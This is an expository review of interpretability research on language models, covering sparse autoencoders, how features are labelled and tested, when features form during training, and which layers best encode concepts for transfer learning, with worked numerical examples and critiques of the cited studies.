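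Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that any neuron is monosemantic. One difficulty is choosing what to compare a concept with. A neuron that separates politicians from random words may respond to people in general, and one that separates politicians from other people may respond to anything political.

Freiesleben sets a higher standard, holding that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds that single units in image classifiers do badly on both conditions. In a study by Bau and colleagues, even the best example units matched the image regions that people had marked by at most 30%. The study counted a 4% match as enough to link a unit to a concept, and it linked as many as 37 units in one network to "airplane". In a follow-up study,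 removing units reduced performance on a class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained networks while discouraging units from responding mainly to one class. This sometimes improved performance, so a network can classify well without such units, as we would expect if it can spread concepts over many units. Freiesleben's evidence counts much more against the claim that single units represent concepts than against the claim that directions in the activations do.

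### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is meant to recover overlapping directions like those for refunds, parcels and passwords. The version here simplifies one used by Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Given an activation h, the autoencoder computes a list of values f and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = σ(W h + b)
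ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The function σ sets most values to zero. Each dᵢ is a dictionary item, a learned direction with as many numbers as the activation, and fᵢ is the strength of that item for the current token. There are usually many more items than dimensions. Training adjusts W, b, c and the items to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d. The squared term is the error in reconstructing the activation, and the other term penalises using many items or using them strongly. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. The penalty includes the length of each item because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every fᵢ, double every dᵢ, and get a lower penalty for the same reconstruction. A popular alternative has no penalty and keeps only the k largest values, where k is often 32.

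The penalty can favour items that combine topics the network stores separately. In the example with three topics, a complaint about refunds and parcels has the activation (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. The penalty is 2λ if the activation is rebuilt from the refund and parcel items, but only λ if it is rebuilt from a single item pointing in its direction. If the two topics often occur together, training may therefore produce an item for "refund for a parcel".

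*Learning to Read Out* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. At least some of the features must therefore reflect the dictionary's training as well as the network.

Reconstructions are also less faithful than a common score suggests. The score compares how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation with how much it rises when zeros replace it. If the loss is normally 2, and rises to 3 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the dictionary has "recovered" 90% of the loss. But going from 2 to 3 raises the model's perplexity from about 7 to 20, a large drop in quality. In 2024, OpenAI reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items left it performing like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

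### How an item gets its label

A dictionary item is a list of numbers, so researchers have to work out what it responds to. They usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the item most strongly, and ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then test the description. In a test called fuzzing, they mark tokens in new examples, and a language model has to decide from the description alone whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the item.

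In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) explains that examples can't settle what a unit or direction represents, because they give only some of the things a concept applies to, not its meaning. Where people see an airplane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, a unit or direction that is most active on the words "furious", "refund" and "cancel" might represent anger, complaints or customer service, and testing it on similar passages can't show which.

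Räz adds that the best label on a limited list may still be wrong, since the right one may not be on the list. Philosophers call this the "bad lot" argument. A language model that writes labels is not limited to a fixed list, but it can still propose only descriptions it can put into words. Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses, because agreement between them is harder to dismiss, though he doesn't think this would give certainty.

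In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether well-labelled features show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random ones of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

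A dictionary can score well even on an untrained network. For the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random networks in many settings, while the control scored close to chance. Several standard measures of reconstruction also did not clearly distinguish the two.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each item. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. An item that responds only to the word "refund" is easy to label correctly, and a random network preserves enough information about the word for a dictionary to find it. The scores depend on how accurate the labels are, whether or not the labelled property is abstract.

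This doesn't rule out that sparse autoencoders can find learned concepts. Heap and colleagues accept that some items in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but object that average scores don't show which ones. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that labelling scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Chess concepts such as a fork (one piece attacking two others) don't correspond to single tokens, so a random network can't supply them as easily.

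### Testing whether the items are useful

Steering with a dictionary item tests whether the item plays a role in what the model does, which a label alone does not establish. If the label is right, adding the item to the activation should change the output in the way the label predicts. In the best-known case, from 2024, Anthropic researchers held an item for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Random text would not have seemed to be about a bridge, so the item clearly had something to do with that topic. But steering at such a high value gives little evidence of what the item does at its ordinary values. Steering also needs controls, as Sadeghi and Becker's random directions show.

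Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether dictionary items make new concepts easier to learn. This is close to the question about transfer learning, because if the items are the concepts that new tasks need, a classifier should need less data to learn from a few relevant items than from the raw activations.

One study compared probes trained on dictionary features with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations. It used activations from Gemma 2 9B and 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. Each dictionary probe was a linear probe trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the task's two labels. To avoid picking a winner by luck, the study chose the best method for each task on one set of data and scored it on another, once with the dictionary probes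 included and once without them.

With plenty of training data, dictionary probes were chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average score. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, made one label much rarer than the other. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement in either case. They did no better than ordinary linear probes when some training examples had the wrong labels, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

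The results from small training sets are evidence that current dictionaries do not contain ready-made concepts for new tasks. They are much weaker evidence that the network itself lacks such concepts, since the ordinary probes may have been using the same concepts directly. A dictionary's reconstruction can also lose information that the raw activation contains.

Defenders can argue that these tasks start with labels, whereas the main use of a dictionary is to find features nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues cite three successes of a different kind: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when there was little labelled data. Each of these studies examined one case. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite failures, including one in which single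 neurons separated geographic information better than dictionary items did. They accept that dictionaries may be useful for other tasks, but they found that simpler methods could also detect misleading correlations and faulty labels, two uses that had seemed promising for dictionaries.

### Good performance from disorganised internals

Some researchers doubt that networks always contain tidy concepts. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture by computing a colour for each position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The others came from ordinary gradient training on the finished picture.

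The outputs were almost identical, but the networks were organised very differently. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that matched no recognisable part. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may also split single concepts into unconnected pieces and mix unrelated concepts together, which would make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

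The experiment shows that a network can perform well on one task without having organised internal representations. It is weak evidence about language models, though, because a network that draws one skull has no other task that would benefit from a separate representation of the mouth, whereas a language model has to predict many kinds of text. If Kumar and colleagues are right about large models, successful transfer must either work despite some disorder or depend on the well-organised parts.

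### When features form during pretraining

Ge and colleagues followed features through the training of two Pythia models using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads activations from many checkpoints of a model, saved during training, at once. Each feature has one strength for a given token but a separate vector for each checkpoint. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, training the crosscoder shrinks the feature's vector there almost to zero, so researchers can tell from the vectors' lengths when the feature appears.

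Some features existed in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded, which fits the finding that dictionaries work on random networks. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. A typical feature's direction before that point was almost unrelated to its direction afterwards, which changed slowly. Most features that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the 32 saved copies, although 20 of those copies came from before step 10,000.

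More complex features tended to peak later. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the correlation between complexity and timing was 0.31, so timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for features with known functions. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These features predict B after A when "A B" has occurred before, which supports copying, a skill that people who doubt the need for shared concepts regard as general.

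*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also used crosscoders on Pythia and found that features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Early features detected particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. Two checkpoints of a model with the same accuracy can therefore have different features available for a new task.

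Neither study shows why the features form. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured whether the prediction loss is especially sensitive to a concept. They trained a linear probe at each of 19 points in training and took the directions its weights define. Then they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which shows how the loss would change if the activation moved slightly, and measured what share of its squared length lay along those directions. They did the same for a probe trained on random labels. If both probes define the same number of directions, the result is

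Concept Energy = log₂(share for the concept / share for the random labels)

If the shares are 6% and 3%, Concept Energy is 1. Wang and colleagues measured it for 12 properties of words and sentences, such as part of speech. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, it did so for 9. This suggests that pressure from the loss often comes before a concept becomes easy for a probe to read.

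However, the order depends on how the peak is defined. When Wang and colleagues used the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model. They also warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that the model uses a concept. For example, the two models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at steps 256 and 128 and then moved away, but probes could still read word frequency from the activations long afterwards.

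### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which starts from words instead of an unlabelled dictionary and finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding that direction to the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later.

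The researchers measured how a small change in the activation at one position would affect the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J(l) gives one direction per token. The averaging in J(l) separates a general readiness to output "soccer" from the activation's effects in one particular sentence. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The J-space is the part of the activation that a few of them can describe, and it typically accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

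In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model named soccer, but when they swapped the soccer direction in its activations for the rugby direction, it named rugby. They then checked whether other directions for the same concepts would work as well. They took the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about [concept]" prompt, subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

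Swapping the parts inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainders were swapped at the same strength. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space.

Swapping one direction changed the model's answer to a specific alternative, which is better evidence of isolated, usable concepts than a label or a probe score. But the method selects directions by their effect on words, which gives those directions an advantage in a test where the model has to name something. The basic method also covers only concepts that fit into one token, and the swaps don't test whether a model would use the same directions to learn a new task.

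Much of what a model uses may also lie outside the J-space. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in the past tense. When the prompt before the passage was a question about the time of the events, "past" appeared among the lens's top words. When the prompt was only a request to continue the passage, "past" did not appear, but Claude still continued in the correct tense.

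## At which depth concepts become readable and features transfer best

An engineer who trains a small output model on a frozen network has to choose which layer's activations to use, and Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. On many tasks, an earlier layer works better than the last one, even though the last layer's activations have been through the most processing. If intermediate layers hold the concepts that new tasks reuse, the layers where concepts are easiest to read should also be good layers for transfer.

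### Layer sweeps and their summaries

In a layer sweep, researchers train the same kind of probe separately on each layer and plot its accuracy against depth. The probes for ambition in Llama 3 8B were one example. To compare many concepts and models, they reduce each curve to a few numbers. Peak accuracy is the highest accuracy at any layer, and peak depth is the layer where it occurs. The centre of mass is the average layer, weighted by accuracy. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, define it as

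centre of mass = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

where a(l) is the accuracy at layer l and the sums run from layer 0 to the last layer, L − 1. Dividing the result by L − 1 gives a depth between 0 and 1, so that models with different numbers of layers are comparable.

The table shows three invented concepts in a five-layer network. Each concept has two labels, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. In the last column, the weight is only the accuracy above 0.50.

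| Concept | Accuracy at layers 0 to 4 | Peak depth | Centre of mass | Centre of mass, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable from the middle on | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Readable everywhere | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Readable only at the end | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

For the first concept, the weighted sum is 0.70 + 1.80 + 2.64 + 3.28 = 8.42. Dividing by the total accuracy, 3.80, gives layer 2.22, or a depth of 0.55. The third concept is unreadable before the last layer, yet its centre of mass is almost the same, because layers where the probe performs at chance still get more than half the weight of the best layer. Peak depth, in contrast, is too sensitive to small errors. In the first row, an error of 0.03 in one accuracy could move the peak from layer 2 to layer 3.

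A peak in probe accuracy also doesn't show where the network computes or stores a concept. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 writes is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. A later layer can also make a concept easier to read without adding any information about it. Suppose layer 5 writes a complaint's urgency, 1 or −1, into a unit that already holds an unrelated value, also 1 or −1. The sum is 0 half the time, and a probe on that unit then has to guess, so its overall accuracy is only 75%. If layer 12 copies the unrelated value from another token and subtracts it, accuracy rises to 100% and peaks there, although layer 5 wrote the urgency.

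### Syntax before semantics, and general before specific

A 2019 study of BERT shaped what researchers expected to find. Ian Tenney and colleagues probed the model for a range of linguistic properties, which became available across its layers in roughly the order in which older language software computed them: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. People often summarise this as syntax before semantics. The order is a tendency over many sentences, and in some cases an early interpretation of a word changed in later layers, once more of the meaning was available.

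In 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested how well features transfer in image networks. They split the ImageNet classes into two halves, trained a network on one half, then froze its first few layers and trained new layers above them on the other half. The earliest layers, which detect things like edges and colours, transferred almost perfectly, while later layers were more specific to the original classes. Accuracy also fell when they froze the layers up to the middle of the network and trained the new layers on the same half as before. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and training new upper layers did not fully restore this.

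Together, these results suggest that the best layers for a new task are the intermediate ones, which already represent meaning but are not yet too specialised.

### Simple and complex concepts

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, proposed that simple concepts become readable in the shallow layers of language models and complex ones only in deeper layers. They trained linear probes on every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Their nine datasets covered facts, emotions and reasoning.

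The curves differed between datasets. For statements about which country a city is in, such as the false claim that Zagreb is in Japan, probe accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and came close to 100%. For sentiment and sarcasm, it rose early and levelled off in the middle layers. On Counterfact, a set of true and false statements on many subjects, probes improved only in deeper layers and remained less accurate. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated reasoning steps, accuracy did not reliably exceed 70% at any layer.

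These results don't establish that complexity determines depth, because Jin and colleagues classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it in the early or middle layers. The claim that easy concepts become readable early is therefore partly true by definition. Testing it would require ranking concepts by complexity without looking at the probe results. By ordinary standards, the city statements and Counterfact involve the same concept, whether a statement of fact is true. Counterfact is more varied, since the city statements are all about where cities are, while Counterfact also covers people's native languages and the makers of cars.

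Their "converging point" is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but it is defined as the last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. On a curve that levels off in the middle and stays flat, that is the final layer.

### Relations between word meanings

Diera and Scherp chose their concepts independently of the probes' results. They used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to collect 1,000 pairs of words for each of four relations: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), hypernyms, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), and hyponyms, where it is more specific (dog, beagle). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as one saying that the two words are connected. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

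At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to choose among the five kinds of pair. They did this for Pythia-70M (six layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). For the two larger models, the table gives the average accuracy over all layers and the accuracy at the best layer.

| Relation | GPT-2: average | Best layer | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Best layer |
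|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The centre of mass was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model, which Diera and Scherp take to mean that most of the evidence lies in the middle layers. But a flat curve also has a centre of mass of 0.5, and some of these curves are nearly flat. For synonyms in Llama, the best layer scored 0.74 with a margin of error of 0.03, so an average layer was about as good. Antonyms and hypernyms varied more with depth. Peak depths followed no consistent order across relations, and most had wide margins of error. As Diera and Scherp conclude, no layer is special for relations. The results fit a signal spread over much of the network at least as well as one concentrated in the middle.

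They also probed what the attention and feed-forward blocks add at each layer. Probes on these additions usually did worse than probes on the full residual stream, as one would expect if the stream accumulates evidence from many layers.

### Concepts with more than one peak

A single peak depth is misleading if a concept becomes readable, fades and becomes readable again. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, looked for such patterns in 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each one, a language model had written 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Instead of training probes, Henry measured at each layer how far apart the two kinds of text were in the last token's activations:

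separation = distance between the two averages / √(average variance within each kind)

The variance here is the total over all the numbers in the activation. A "concept allocation zone" is the set of layers around a peak in this curve, between the low points on either side.

Many curves had several peaks, with an average of 2.2 zones per concept per model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, credibility peaked at layers 9 and 45. Where a concept had two peaks, the directions separating the texts at those depths had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The network may represent credibility in two different ways or gradually rotate one representation, and Henry's data don't show which.

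The number of zones depends on how large a peak must be to count. With a threshold of 10% of the curve's maximum, GPT-2 XL had seven zones for the seven concepts, and with a threshold of 0.5% it had ten.

Separation and readability can also peak at different layers. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in one unit that barely varies otherwise, while a second unit, unrelated to the concept, has a variance of 100. The separation is then only about 0.2, although a linear probe could classify every text correctly using only the first unit. If a later layer reduces the second unit's variance to 1, the separation rises to about 2, but the concept is no more readable to a linear probe. Henry acknowledges that the measure doesn't always track linear readability.

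The first version of the study, from May 2026, reported that concepts peak in a fairly consistent order across models, but the corrected version, from August 2026, retracted this result. Henry compared each model's order with the average order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the first version, the median τ was 0.47, and τ was positive in all 26 models tested. In the corrected version, the median was 0.05, and τ was positive in only 17 of 29 models, which is consistent with chance.

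Much of the difference comes from how one chooses a concept's main peak. The corrected figure uses the zone with the highest combined score for prominence, width and how strongly the activations vary along a single direction. Using the zone with the highest separation instead gives a median of 0.43 on the same data. Henry's companion study of 17 concepts in 28 models also used the highest peak and found 0.40. Whether concepts appear in a consistent order therefore depends heavily on which peak is used.

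The depth at which a concept peaks also depends on the texts used. When Henry replaced the pairs with ones written by 14 different language models, a concept's peak typically moved by about 9% of the network's depth, or three layers in a 32-layer model. That is enough to change the order of concepts that peak close together.

### Middle layers against the last on 32 tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) investigated which layer is best for transfer. They took text embeddings (one vector per text) from every layer of several models, including the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention by updating a running state. They scored the embeddings on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark. Ten were classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' queries by purpose. Nine compared the similarity of sentence pairs with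 human ratings, six involved grouping texts by topic, four involved ranking texts by relevance, and three involved identifying pairs with the same meaning.

On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16% in absolute terms, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

The first of these findings is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the best of many layers with a single fixed one. If 24 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, one of the first 23 would beat the last on 96% of tasks. The size of the improvement is better evidence. Chance might account for much of a 2% gain, but it could hardly account for a 16% gain averaged over many tasks.

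Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token, while the middle layers have discarded distracting detail and kept what matters. They measure this compression with an entropy. For a text whose token vectors form the rows of a matrix Z, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, divided by their sum. Each p is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The prompt entropy is

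prompt entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17, close to the zero for a single direction. A low prompt entropy means that the tokens in a text have similar vectors or that a few directions dominate.

In Pythia, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. This dip was deeper in larger models and deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. This fits the idea that compression makes the middle layers useful. But intermediate layers also outperformed the last layer in BERT, where entropy stayed high at every depth, and in Mamba, where it was fairly flat, so a sharp dip is not necessary for the advantage.

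Four of the five image transformers tested became steadily better at classifying ImageNet photographs up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best in its middle layers and had a similar dip in entropy. AIM learned to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text token by token. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of sequential prediction causes the pattern.

Sequential prediction can't fully explain the middle-layer advantage on text, though, because BERT also shows it and, like RoBERTa, learned by filling in hidden words. BEiT learned in a similar way, by filling in hidden image patches, yet it was one of the image models that improved up to the last layer. The difference may lie in the tasks, since image classification is a much narrower test than 32 assorted language tasks.

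### A peak in intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a phase in which activations have high intrinsic dimension, which looks like the opposite of compression. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe locally how a set of activations varies. For example, points along a bent wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although stating a point's position in the room takes three numbers.

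The estimate relies on how quickly a point's neighbours spread out. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as rᵈ. Reaching twice as many neighbours therefore means going 2^(1/d) times as far, which gives

d ≈ ln 2 / ln(distance to neighbour 2k / distance to neighbour k)

With k = 32, a typical value in the study, the dimension is about 2 if the 64th nearest neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 32nd, and about 20 if it is only 1.035 times as far away. Cheng and colleagues fitted a more exact version of this relationship to all the points at once.

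The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia, each with about 7 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The texts were 20-word sequences from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and the last token's activation represented each sequence.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below 4,096. In four models, its peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Pythia's peak also grew during training, so it reflects something the network learned about the structure of text.

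To find out what the networks do at this depth, Cheng and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on five tasks. Two surface tasks were to identify a sentence's length and whether it contained certain words. The other three were to detect whether a sentence had been altered by swapping two neighbouring words, reversing the order of two clauses, or replacing a word with a random one, as in "a cup of gravity". Performance on the surface tasks fell as the dimension rose, while performance on the other three generally levelled off within the peak. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance, so they were not simply memorising.

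They also trained linear classifiers to detect favourable film reviews and toxic comments. These classifiers also reached roughly their final accuracy within the peak and kept it afterwards. In OPT, the peak came later, and the accuracies levelled off later too. This is the best evidence in the study that the peak and the levelling off are connected, because it rules out that both just occur at a fixed fraction of the network's depth.

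Calling this a transition to abstract processing slightly overstates the test results. All three non-surface tasks involve spotting a damaged sentence, and damage usually makes words harder to predict, so a probe might be detecting how poorly the network predicted the words rather than syntax or meaning. Cheng and colleagues also dropped the tests for tense and for singular and plural because probes did almost perfectly on them across the layers. They suspected flaws in the data, but the results on those tests don't suggest that grammatical information first becomes readable at the peak.

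Scores on the tests for syntax and meaning levelled off within the same stretch of layers. In most of the models that stretch is about a dozen layers long, so syntax could still level off before meaning.

### Compression or expansion

The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy describes how the token vectors within one text differ, while Cheng and colleagues measured how the last-token vectors of many texts differ. Suppose that, in the middle layers, every token vector in a complaint takes on information about the subject of the whole complaint. The vectors within each complaint then become more alike, which lowers prompt entropy. The last-token vectors of different complaints become less alike, and if complaints differ in many independent ways, the intrinsic dimension rises.

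Results from Pythia are consistent with this account. In the middle layers, larger and more fully trained models have lower prompt entropy and higher intrinsic dimension. However, the studies used different sizes of Pythia, and nobody has shown that the same process produces both changes.

Prompt entropy and intrinsic dimension would also give different results on many of the same sets of vectors. Entropy weights each direction by squared length, so one extreme token can dominate it. If one of a text's 20 tokens has a vector 30 times as long as the others, that token accounts for 900/919, or 98%, of the total squared length. The prompt entropy is then close to zero, however varied the other 19 tokens are. Intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between near neighbours, so a single extreme point hardly affects it. Conversely, a curve that winds evenly through ten directions has an entropy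 of ln 10 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

However, Skean and colleagues prove that very low prompt entropy limits how widely the average vectors of different texts can spread. Their proof assumes randomly generated inputs and a model that treats all directions alike, so it provides little evidence about trained language models.

Pooling, the way researchers turn many token vectors into one, may matter as much as the formula. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues found that semantic information was concentrated where intrinsic dimension was low, after the first peak. They averaged over tokens and used nearest neighbours to measure the information, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. Cheng and colleagues think these different methods may explain part of the difference in findings.

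Averaging also makes concepts readable earlier, as it did for ambition, because an average includes every word from the start.

### A fall at the last layer or a plateau

The other apparent conflict is about the final layers. Skean and colleagues found that the last layer is worse than the middle layers, while Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy stayed roughly constant after its peak. Their methods differ in several ways that could explain the difference.

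| | Skean and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, Mamba, Pythia, Llama 3 and variants | Five transformers of about 7 billion weights |
| Measure of spread | Mainly tokens within a text | Last tokens of different texts |
| Tasks | 32 embedding tasks | Five probing tasks, sentiment and toxicity |
| Reading the answer | Mostly distances between texts | Trained probes |
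| After the middle layers | Performance falls | Performance stays level |

The most important difference is probably how the answer is read from the activations. Of the 32 embedding tasks, 22 depend on which texts are close together, and the benchmark normally scores them without training a classifier. A trained probe can ignore irrelevant directions in the activations, but those directions still affect the distances between texts.

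A model might represent each of three reviews with two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second to help predict the next token. In a middle layer, review A is (1, 0.5), B is (1, −0.5) and C is (−1, 0.5). The cosine similarity is 0.6 between A and B, which are both favourable, and −0.6 between A and C. The last layer multiplies the second number by ten, giving (1, 5), (1, −5) and (−1, 5). The similarity is then −0.92 between A and B and 0.92 between A and C. A task based on similarity would now match A with C, the unfavourable review, although a linear probe could still read sentiment perfectly from the first number.

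This can't explain everything, because intermediate layers also performed best on classification tasks, for which the benchmark does train a classifier. The amount of training data may matter there. The benchmark typically uses a small sample per label, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on 20,000 reviews. With few examples, large irrelevant variation makes it harder for a classifier to find the right direction, even if that direction exists.

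Pooling could also contribute, but its effect is hard to judge because Skean and colleagues don't state how they combined tokens for the 32 tasks. They average the token vectors when they compare the spread of different texts. The conflict may also be partly a matter of degree, since a 2% fall would look much like a plateau on a graph.

A middle layer is therefore a sensible first choice for the engineer with 200 labelled complaints. She can test it with a sweep across layers, but so few examples won't reveal small differences in accuracy. If she holds out 40 complaints and a layer classifies 85% of them correctly, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points.

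### What a shared profile shows about cause

Several models have similar profiles, so the profiles are unlikely to be quirks of one network. This similarity doesn't show that compression or high dimension makes features transfer.

Skean and colleagues found that every measure they tried, including entropy, correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of one Pythia model. But neighbouring layers are similar, so the layers of one network are not independent observations. Any two quantities that change smoothly with depth and peak or bottom out at about the same layer will be strongly correlated or anticorrelated. The measures that tracked performance best in Pythia also differed from those that tracked it best in BERT.

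Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak in dimension predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Its 15 points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text. Better training could cause both an early peak and good predictions.

Probes and sentiment classifiers level off at similar depths, but this is also less informative than it seems, because the classifiers are themselves linear probes. Detecting swapped words and recognising a favourable review are different tasks. Both could become possible in the same layers because the second relies on the first, or because the last token needs several layers to gather information from the rest of the text. In the latter case, many properties of the whole text would become readable at about the same depth, whether or not any depends on another.

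Researchers have to change the network to tell these explanations apart. Cheng and colleagues propose removing layers, or limiting the dimension of particular layers, and measuring the effect on language processing. If sentiment classifiers did just as well without the peak in dimension, high dimension would be a by-product.

Henry reports some interventions of this kind on single concepts. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, a concept's direction persisted after its zone, so removing it suppressed the concept about equally well at any of those layers and did the least damage to other predictions in late ones. This was contrary to Henry's prediction that the middle of the zone would offer the best suppression for the least damage. In a pilot experiment that measured the effect on the next token directly, removing the direction at its peak had no more effect than removing it at a comparable layer elsewhere.

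## Whether a concept found in one setting carries over to others

Most of the probes discussed so far were tested on examples much like their training examples. An engineer whose probe recognises urgent complaints may also want it to work on emails from hospital patients, or on complaints in German. She can check whether it does by applying it to the new texts without retraining it. If the probe still works, the network may represent urgency in the same way in both settings. If the probe fails, it may have learned something that accompanied urgency only in the original complaints, such as exclamation marks.

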